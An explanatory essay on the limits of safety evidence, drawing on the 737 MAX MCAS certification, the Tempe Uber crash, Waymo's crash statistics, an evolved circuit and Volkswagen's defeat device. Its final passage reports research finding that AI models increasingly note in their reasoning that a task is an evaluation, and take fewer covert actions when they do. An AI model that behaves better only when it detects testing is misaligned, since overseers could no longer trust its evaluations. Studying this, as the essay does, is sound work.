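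Boeing analysed sensor failures only for the worst combination, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. It already considered this combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, and so missed how dangerous false readings from a single sensor had become. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* describes a failure analysis in which Boeing rated a sensor failure as potentially catastrophic but acceptable because it was extremely unlikely. Boeing treated that analysis as an internal document, so the FAA never reviewed it.

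Boeing did not update the safety assessment of MCAS after revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the aircraft flew with revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the assessment needed no update.

Boeing's programme leaders approved the low-speed redesign of MCAS on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

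The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, later compiled a detailed history of the certification. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020) draws on that history to report what different FAA staff said they had known. The House committee's interviews cover Boeing's side.

| People | What they knew at certification |
|---|---|
| FAA flight-test staff | Boeing had made MCAS more powerful |
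| Key FAA certification engineers | They said they did not know about the increase |
| FAA staff who set the level of pilot training | They also said they did not know |
| Boeing's chief project engineer | He approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly |
| Airline pilots | Their manuals did not describe MCAS |

According to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*, some of the final flight tests in late 2016 used the older, weaker MCAS because Boeing was still updating it. Those tests therefore could not show how the updated version would behave.

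### Delegation to Boeing's staff

The FAA first delegated about 40 per cent of the project's certification plans to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans. Two safety analyses covered MCAS, and the FAA originally meant to approve both itself. In December 2016 it accepted a revision of the stabiliser analysis and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a revision of the flight-control computer analysis because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

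The FAA office that oversaw all of Boeing's airliner programmes had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees doing the FAA's work. It also found layers of procedure that discouraged those employees from taking concerns straight to the FAA.

The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 "issue papers" to record how they settled difficult certification questions, but none was specifically about MCAS. The review team thought writing one would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators, leaving a pilot unable to raise the nose with the column alone.

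### Two accidents and a risk estimate

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS more than twenty times while the pilots struggled to keep the nose up. The Indonesian investigators' final report, quoted by the House committee, explains that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for the ordinary speed trim system, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster.

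The pilots' procedure for a stabiliser that moved by itself included switching off its motor. But if they did this before trimming the aircraft back, they had to turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which becomes harder to move as the aircraft flies faster or gets further out of trim. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions based on this procedure to the flight manual. The order did not mention MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines three days later.

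The FAA also estimated the risk of leaving the aircraft in service and did not ground it. Such an estimate depends heavily on what share of crews is expected to recover. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies three million hours a year and a sensor sticks at a falsely high reading once every million hours. If one in 100 crews facing this fault loses control, there would be about one crash every 33 years. If one in three does, there would be about one a year.

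The Lion Air crash, 17 months after the MAX entered service, helps to distinguish between these assumptions. Even if all 1,000 aircraft had flown from the start, the chance of at least one crash in that time would be about 4 per cent on the first assumption and 76 per cent on the second. Somebody who had thought the two equally likely before the crash should then consider the second about 95 per cent likely. The FAA could reply that its new instructions would help crews recover, but it would need evidence for this.

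Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after every other civil aviation authority had done so. In a later report, summarised by HSToday, an inspector general warned that the FAA might still not consistently use the most effective methods of assessing risk after a safety event.

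### What the inquiries disagree about

The inquiries agree that the FAA's engineers did not understand MCAS well enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS and reported that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first accident.

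The accounts draw different conclusions about the process. The audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established procedure, though the guidance had gaps. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, two senior Republicans on the House committee similarly said that the FAA had followed its process, but on assumptions it now had to reconsider. The committee's Democratic staff argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed", and they accused the FAA of serving Boeing's interests. The review team was less sure that the aircraft did comply. It asked the FAA to re-examine three rules, and could not work out how Boeing had shown compliance with one of them, on the autopilot.

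The review team and the auditors also differed on delegation. The review team held that extensive delegation need not make aircraft less safe if the FAA stays closely involved. It blamed the FAA's limited involvement and awareness in this case, and believed that more direct involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS. The auditors put more weight on the structure of the delegation arrangement, which did not ensure that Boeing's delegates were independent enough.

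Boeing denies that it hid MCAS, and told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly named the system to regulators and called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS. It objected to what Boeing had emphasised and left out, but found it hard to know whether Boeing had meant to deceive. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of defrauding the FAA.

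### What kind of evidence would have caught it

MCAS, the 737 MAX flight control software often cited by people who want designs to be understandable, had a simple mechanism. When one sensor showed a high angle of attack, the software moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, and it could do so again. A reviewer could have learned this from one paragraph. An engineer who read it would probably ask what happens if the sensor is wrong, and at least one did. In December 2015 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In June 2016 another employee, answering a similar question, wrote that MCAS would shut down if the data were faulty, but it did not shut down in the accidents.

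MCAS was hard for reviewers to understand because Boeing left out important facts and scattered others across many documents. After the first crash, an FAA review concluded that an independent reader could not have understood the full system from its safety assessment. The remedy is a complete description that someone is required to read and question. The case gives little guidance on neural networks, which may remain hard to understand even after full disclosure.

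Better behavioural evidence might also have exposed the danger. A false angle-of-attack reading can set off several warnings at once, and the review team found that Boeing's analysis had not allowed for how these might distract a crew from the moving stabiliser. Boeing ran no tests designed to find out how ordinary pilots would cope with MCAS. It could have put ten airline crews in a simulator and, without warning them, made one sensor read falsely high just after take-off. If one crew in three would lose control, the chance that all ten would cope is less than 2 per cent. The test would miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time if only one crew in 100 would lose control.

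The testers could have made each of the aircraft's sensors fail in turn without knowing about MCAS, but they would have needed a simulator that behaved like the aircraft. When the review team tried Boeing's engineering simulator, its hand wheel did not reproduce the forces a pilot would feel in flight, so a crew using it would have found the last step of the recovery easier than it really was.

The case is also only weak evidence against relying on tests. Boeing had an alarming test result and did not pass it on, so this was as much a failure of disclosure as of testing. If the software had compared the two sensors and switched itself off when they disagreed, it could have handled a single false reading even without anyone analysing the rest of MCAS.

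### Redesign and reform

Boeing rebuilt MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they differ too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that pilots are unable to raise the nose by pulling back on the control column.

The FAA approved the aircraft's return to service on 18 November 2020. This time it made the compliance findings on the design changes itself, and according to HSToday it required Boeing to document how the changes affected the speed trim system and the safety of the aircraft. Whistleblowers' accounts led the Senate Commerce Committee to investigate, and its staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's new simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Assumptions about pilots' reaction times were among those that most needed an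 independent check.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It addresses non-disclosure by requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail. It also addresses the independence of delegates, the company employees who act on the FAA's behalf, by giving the agency a say in who they are.

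The technical rules took longer to change. An advisory committee had recommended changes to the FAA's system safety rule in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review complained in 2019 that the delay let applicants use "geriatric guidance". The FAA issued a new rule in 2024, along with its *System Design and Analysis* guidance. The new rule alone might not have kept MCAS from passing review, because an applicant who assumes that pilots will respond in four seconds can still classify a failure as less than catastrophic and rely on a single sensor, unless an assessor asks for evidence about the pilots.

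The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the Department of Transportation inspector general's 2021 audit, but the inspector general's office still listed two as open in June 2026. One is to improve the procedures of the group that evaluates pilot training, including keeping formal records of what it approves. The other is to update the rule for modified aircraft to cover new technology added to old designs. Boeing's reviewers had no obligation to re-examine an unchanged sensor when the 737 MAX combined the two.

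## Testing automated driving when its perception is opaque

In both 737 MAX accidents, a sensor gave false readings. An automated car can kill somebody without any part malfunctioning, because its software can misinterpret accurate sensor data. Most automated cars recognise objects with neural networks, and an engineer cannot tell from a network's weights what it will fail to recognise. The evidence about a car's perception is therefore mostly behavioural, and its value depends on which situations the tests included.

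### Harm with no part broken

A camera with no fault may still fail to distinguish a person in a dark coat from the hedge behind her. Carmakers use the standard ISO 26262 to deal with broken parts. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault. It defines the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies".

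An insufficiency can be in the specification, for example if nobody decided what the car should do when a police officer waves it through a red light. It can also be in performance, like the camera's trouble with the coat. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance on the road, such as dusk or low sun, that makes an insufficiency cause dangerous behaviour.

Duplicating the camera doesn't help, just as duplicating a part doesn't help with a design fault, but a different kind of sensor, such as radar, may detect what the camera cannot. The software company itemis points out that an analysis limited to faults will miss hazards that arise without one.

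### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The car's radar, and then its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detected the woman in good time.

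| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
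| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the system reclassified the woman walking across the road, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object with no known movement. The designers also had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres within its own braking limits.

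The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, to avoid violent, unnecessary manoeuvres after false alarms. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator in the driver's seat time to take over, but the system did not alert her. After the delay, the hardest braking the system was permitted to use could not prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at about 39 miles per hour.

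The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, so it was relying on the operator to catch the mistakes it expected its perception system to make.

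Uber's fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if the system had never made a comparable mistake on those trips, the zero-failure bound would support only the claim that such mistakes happen on no more than one in about 17,000 trips. It would support no claim about how the system handles somebody pushing a bicycle across the road at night, unless that had happened often during the trips.

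### Taking the hazard through ISO 21448

An engineer who follows ISO 21448 starts with the hazard, here that the car does not brake for a person crossing its path, and then looks for insufficiencies that could cause it. The Tempe system's specification was insufficient because it left out people crossing away from crosswalks. The system also had performance insufficiencies, including the unstable classification. The triggering condition was a pedestrian with a bicycle crossing between junctions.

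Next she changes the design or restricts its use. After the crash, Uber made the system keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object, and allowed it to brake as hard as its limits permit even when it cannot avoid a collision. Uber could also have reduced the car's speed on such roads at night. This would have narrowed the car's *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work.

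The standard sorts the situations a car might meet into four areas:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers confirm by test that the car copes | Engineers change the design or restrict its use, then test again |
| **Unknown** | No harm results, but nobody has evidence of this | Engineers search for these cases and estimate how much risk they add |

A crossing like the one in Tempe stays in the unknown hazardous area until somebody thinks of it or a car records it. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* explains that the developer must show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones.

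The engineer decides when to stop testing by setting an *acceptance criterion*, the amount of risk that may remain, and a *validation target*, the amount of evidence needed to show that the car meets the criterion. Suppose the criterion is at most one collision of this kind per 100 million miles. The zero-failure bound then requires about 300 million miles without such a collision. But if somebody crosses in front of the car away from a crosswalk once every 1,000 miles, the same criterion allows one failure in 100,000 such crossings, and 300,000 crossings without a failure would be enough. Engineers can run that many in a computer simulation, though they could not stage them on a road.

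### Choosing the scenarios

Engineers organise such tests around *logical scenarios*, which describe a type of situation by its variables and their ranges. For this hazard, the variables might be the car's speed (25 to 45 miles per hour), the person's walking speed, her distance from the car when she steps out, the lighting, and what she is pushing or carrying. Choosing a value for each variable gives a *concrete scenario* that a simulator can run. Five variables with ten values each give 100,000 concrete scenarios.

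Many of these are rare, so engineers weight the results by exposure, meaning how often each kind occurs in traffic. Suppose one such crossing in 1,000 involves a person pushing a bicycle in the dark. A random sample of 300,000 crossings would include only about 300 of these, so the testers simulate 30,000 of them and find that the car fails in 30, or one in 1,000. Multiplying by the exposure gives one failure per million crossings of all kinds, a tenth of what the criterion allows. But if such crossings are actually ten times as common, these failures alone reach the criterion's limit. The testers cannot discover this error in simulation, because the exposure figure has to come from real roads.

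A coarse grid of values can also miss failures, because a network may classify a person correctly at two light levels and wrongly at one in between.

Some simulators skip perception and give the planning software a list of correctly labelled objects. These would have missed the changing labels in Tempe. To reproduce those changes, engineers need recorded or realistic artificial sensor data. They also need track tests with a dummy and a real bicycle to check whether the artificial data is realistic enough. Road testing is slower, but it can produce situations that nobody thought to simulate.

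Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its system in place of a driver involved. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence that the system avoids common human mistakes. But studying crashes caused by people is a poor way to find mistakes that only a machine would make, such as losing the record of where a pedestrian was a moment ago.

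### Estimating what nobody has seen

A developer cannot list the unknown situations, but can estimate how often they will occur. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the types of event that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a fleet has recorded 2,000 unusual events, and 40 of them were the only example of their type. The estimated chance that the next event will be of a new type is

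40 ÷ 2,000 = 2 per cent

Of the 2,000 recorded events, 40 were each the only one of their type, so any of them would have counted as a new type if it had come last. About two of the next 100 events should therefore be of types that nobody has recorded.

The estimate assumes that the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions, so a move from Phoenix to a city with snow would make it too low. It also depends on how finely the engineers divide events into types. If "pedestrian outside a crossing" is one type, it will soon have many examples, but "pedestrian pushing a bicycle outside a crossing at night" may have only one. The estimate also doesn't measure how many of the new types are dangerous. If one in 50 is, the car will meet a new dangerous type in 0.04 per cent of unusual events, but that fraction of one in 50 would be a guess.

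Opaque perception also makes failures harder to find, because the car's own software often selects which events to record. The Tempe system classified the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, so a search of its logs for unusual pedestrians would not have found her. Developers can reduce this problem by having people or a separate program label a random sample of the raw sensor data, including hours in which the software flagged nothing unusual.

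### What the mileage shows

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. The American death rate on the roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars had a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety before release by test driving alone.

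By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas, almost the distance in the first calculation. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, and counts every crash its cars were in, regardless of fault. The crash counts in this table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only in charts, so those in the table are approximate and calculated as if the human rate were exact.

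| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The reductions have held up as the fleet has grown. After 56.7 million miles, Waymo had reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and the figure is now 93 per cent. The weakest result for injuries is in rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88, about half of the 169 expected.

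These are Waymo's own calculations, though its staff have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and outsiders can download the data and repeat the analysis. The human benchmark comes from police records for the same counties. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

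Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. The 95 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes is less certain because it rests on only three crashes. Waymo cannot always get in time the police report it needs to classify a crash, and if three more serious crashes had gone uncounted for this reason, the reduction would be 90 per cent.

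Average human drivers are also an easy standard to beat, since they include drunk drivers and people in old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo's driving with claims for people driving recent models. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injuries. Waymo has also compared how well its system avoids collisions with how well a sober, attentive driver would. It cannot yet compare its crash rate with that of such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

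None of these objections seems large enough to erase the difference, so there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than average drivers would have on the same streets. The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for them because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. Waymo's total also combines many versions of the software, so it does not test the version now on the road.

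### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. In the autumn of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, began recording Waymo's cars driving past. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

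Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November, and in December it announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles to fix the fault. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the violations continued, and that by late January the Austin school district had counted 23 and Atlanta's schools nine. Both districts asked Waymo to stop offering rides while children travelled to and from school. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the recall worked, and found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had installed the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

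Waymo's crash rates could not have revealed that its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision. If one in 5,000 illegal passes hit a child, the crash record would probably show no such collision until the fleet had committed thousands of violations. A scenario test with a stopped bus could have exposed the fault much earlier, provided the testers varied the pattern of lights and kept watching after the car first stopped.

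Waymo says it handles school buses better than people do. It may be right, since people also break the law against passing a stopped school bus. On 12 January, six vehicles passed the same stopped bus in Austin, and only one was Waymo's. But nobody can check the claim without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter and how many they pass.

That incident also shows why testing the driving software alone is not enough. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car had stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove on.

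A different dispute followed in January 2026, when a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run out from behind a stopped vehicle. She had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14, according to its model. The comparison assumes that both drivers were going 17 when the child came into view. A careful driver who saw a school and a queue of parents' cars might already have been going more slowly. NHTSA is investigating how the car is designed to behave near schools, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits.

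Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This supports keeping a fleet with a good average safety record on the road, but it doesn't justify tolerating a known fault that the company can correct, or continuing to drive past schools at closing time until the fault is corrected.

### What regulators ask for in 2026

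In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. One version is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The version for countries with type approval is not yet in force. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), the countries concerned have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

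Both versions require the manufacturer to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The car must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", in the words of Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which examined the draft of the global version, the manufacturer must also:

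- run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the vehicle
- define the operational design domain, including roads, weather and lighting
- test by simulation, on tracks and on roads, and show that the simulations are credible
- monitor the cars in service, investigate safety problems and report them
- fit a recorder that stores safety data.

The draft sets no numerical limits. For instance, it requires that the system's driving not cause a collision, but doesn't specify how many simulated crossings would show this. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces minutes in which Japan's representative explained that the rules depend more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. A fixed test could not cover every street, and manufacturers could tune their cars to pass it. But without numbers, two authorities could read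 the same safety case and reach different decisions. China's representative said her country's regulation would add more detailed provisions.

The United States has no federal regulation specifically for automated driving, and Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into law. NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls, so it mostly acts after cars have entered service, as it did with the school buses. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority.

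Carmakers can use ISO/PAS 8800 for the learned components themselves. This voluntary specification, which ISO published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the component, control its training and test data as carefully as they would a design, and argue from evidence that errors in its output will not make the vehicle unreasonably dangerous.

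### When one network does all the driving

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash second by second because Uber's system worked in stages and recorded the result of each one. It detected an object, classified it, predicted its path and planned the car's response. Investigators could see that prediction had failed after detection had worked, so Uber knew what to change.

Some developers now train a single network to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking, or into a path for the car to follow. Such an *end-to-end* system may never label an object as a bicycle. If the car hit a pedestrian, investigators would have the sensor data and the car's movements, but they might not be able to interpret anything the network computed in between.

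An end-to-end network weakens the analysis that ISO 21448 calls for, in which engineers verify sensing, planning and actuation separately before testing the whole vehicle. The network merges sensing and planning, so more of the evidence for safety has to come from tests of the complete car, and engineers need to run many more of them. Suppose the camera and lidar in a staged system each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and engineers can show that the misses are independent. A few thousand tests of each sensor then support a rate of about one in a million for both missing the same pedestrian. With an end-to-end network, engineers need about three million tests of the whole system to support the same rate.

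Developers can also train the network to output its detections, for example by drawing boxes around pedestrians. Investigators can examine these boxes, but the network may draw one correctly and still steer as if nobody were there. A runtime monitor with its own sensors could catch some of these errors, although it too would have to recognise pedestrians.

Regulators have only begun to consider the problem. GlobalAutoRegs lists end-to-end systems among the topics for a UN working group that will meet in The Hague in December 2026. One question for such a group is how much testing an update should require. In a staged system, engineers can correct the rule for school buses and concentrate their tests on the parts that use it. Retraining an end-to-end network on more examples of school buses can change any of its weights, and therefore how it behaves at an ordinary junction, so the manufacturer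 also has to repeat tests unrelated to buses.

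## When a design behaves differently in service than under test

Repeating tests after every update helps only if the design behaves in use as it did in the tests. All behavioural evidence relies on this assumption. The assumption can fail because the design depends on some feature of the laboratory that nobody noticed, because its maker programmed it to perform well under test, or because it learned to tell tests from real use.

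### A circuit that depended on its surroundings

Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit of 1996 had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, with a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how a computer found the design by trial and error. The computer generated fifty random configurations for a 100-cell corner of a reprogrammable chip. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored the configuration by how much its average output differed between the two frequencies. High scorers were more likely to become parents of the next fifty, to which the computer also made a few random changes.

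After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Many people had thought the task impossible because Thompson had given the circuit no clock and each cell reacts about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

Thompson then investigated which cells the circuit needed. Only about half had any path of connections to the output. He fixed cells at a constant value one after another, leaving each one fixed if the circuit still worked, until 32 remained active. Some of these 32 had no path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit work less well, in one case severely. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. His automatic test missed some of these effects because fixing certain cells one at a time made too little difference to detect, although fixing all of them together made a noticeable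 difference.

The circuit had evolved at 31°C, give or take five degrees. Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each temperature, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. The circuit's only measure of time was the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. When he moved the design from its original corner to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Further tests at 31°C in the original corner would not have revealed either weakness.

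As a remedy, Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This is still behavioural testing, but somebody has to know which conditions to vary. Analysis can help even when it is incomplete. Engineers who studied the circuit later never fully explained how it measured the tones, and neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips worked. But they found that every cycle of the input resets the circuit to a known state, so it is very unlikely to start misbehaving after weeks of use, which five-second tests could not have shown.

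### Volkswagen's defeat device

Recirculating exhaust gas through a diesel engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs and wears out the car's filter. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to use less recirculation when nobody is measuring. Regulators traditionally measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published speed profile. One American test lasts 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. Because the profile is published, any laboratory can repeat the test, but manufacturers also know exactly how the car will be driven during it.

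*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how a team at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. A state laboratory also tested two of the cars on rollers.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
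| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The team checked all three cars for fault codes and drove them with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. But the road tests did not show why emissions rose. Car B met the limit on flat stretches of motorway with cruise control on, so hills and traffic might have explained the rise. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using a *defeat device*, which makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can expect in normal use.

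According to *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017), the engine controller, made by Bosch, normally began each drive in test mode. Later versions of its software compared the distance covered and the time elapsed with up to seven pairs of curves, several of which closely matched official test cycles. Once the car had strayed outside every pair, the software switched to its road settings. Suppose one pair allows between 5 and 6 kilometres after ten minutes. A driver on a clear motorway might have covered 15 by then, while a car on rollers would stay between the curves until the test ended. Staying in test mode on the road only kept emissions low for longer, but switching to road settings during a test could have made the car fail.

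Contag and colleagues worked this out from the controller's code and from technical documents that circulate among people who modify engines. They then wrote a program to search other versions of the code for the same pattern, in which the software looks up two curves for the same moment and compares the distance covered with both. The program flagged a possible defeat device in 406 of the 926 versions they examined. In at least 247 of these, the result of the check changed the exhaust recirculation settings.

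Contag and colleagues had two advantages that an assessor might not have. They knew there was a device to find, because Volkswagen had already admitted using it, and they knew what form it took. By reading the code of the Fiat 500X, they found what they considered another defeat device. This one used only a timer, so their program could not detect it. It cleaned the car's nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting laboratory tests.

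### Road tests and disclosure in Europe

European rules now require both road tests and disclosure. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) introduced a road-test procedure, but acknowledged that one test before approval cannot cover the full range of traffic and weather. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, to give manufacturers time to adapt.

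The 2016 rules also required manufacturers to declare their "auxiliary emission strategies". *Light-Duty Vehicles*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, quotes the legal definition, which covers any strategy that replaces or modifies the normal one for a specific purpose under specific conditions. For example, a manufacturer might reduce exhaust recirculation in severe cold to protect the engine. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1832* (2018) gave authorities a common method for judging these strategies. It also required authorities to test a share of approved models in service each year, because manufacturers had reported very few failures in their own checks even though they were recalling cars over emissions.

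Disclosure is weak protection against a dishonest applicant. The ICCT, a research group on clean transport, pointed out in 2016 that American rules required manufacturers to list and justify every auxiliary device, and Volkswagen still sold its cars there. But disclosure makes road tests more informative. If a car's emissions rise on a mild day and no declared strategy explains the rise, the authority has grounds to demand the code. Europe's Euro 7 rules keep the requirement to declare strategies, and a 2026 European Commission document lists the absence of "manipulation devices" as a separate item for approval.

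### AI models that recognise evaluations

A language model can come to behave differently under test without anybody programming it to. Safety tests often have recognisable features, such as a fictional company and a contrived temptation to break a rule. A model may learn in training to spot these features, and behave better when it does.

In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported how often models mentioned in their written reasoning that a task was an evaluation. Over one OpenAI training run, the rate rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. They also found evidence that recognising a test made models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction.

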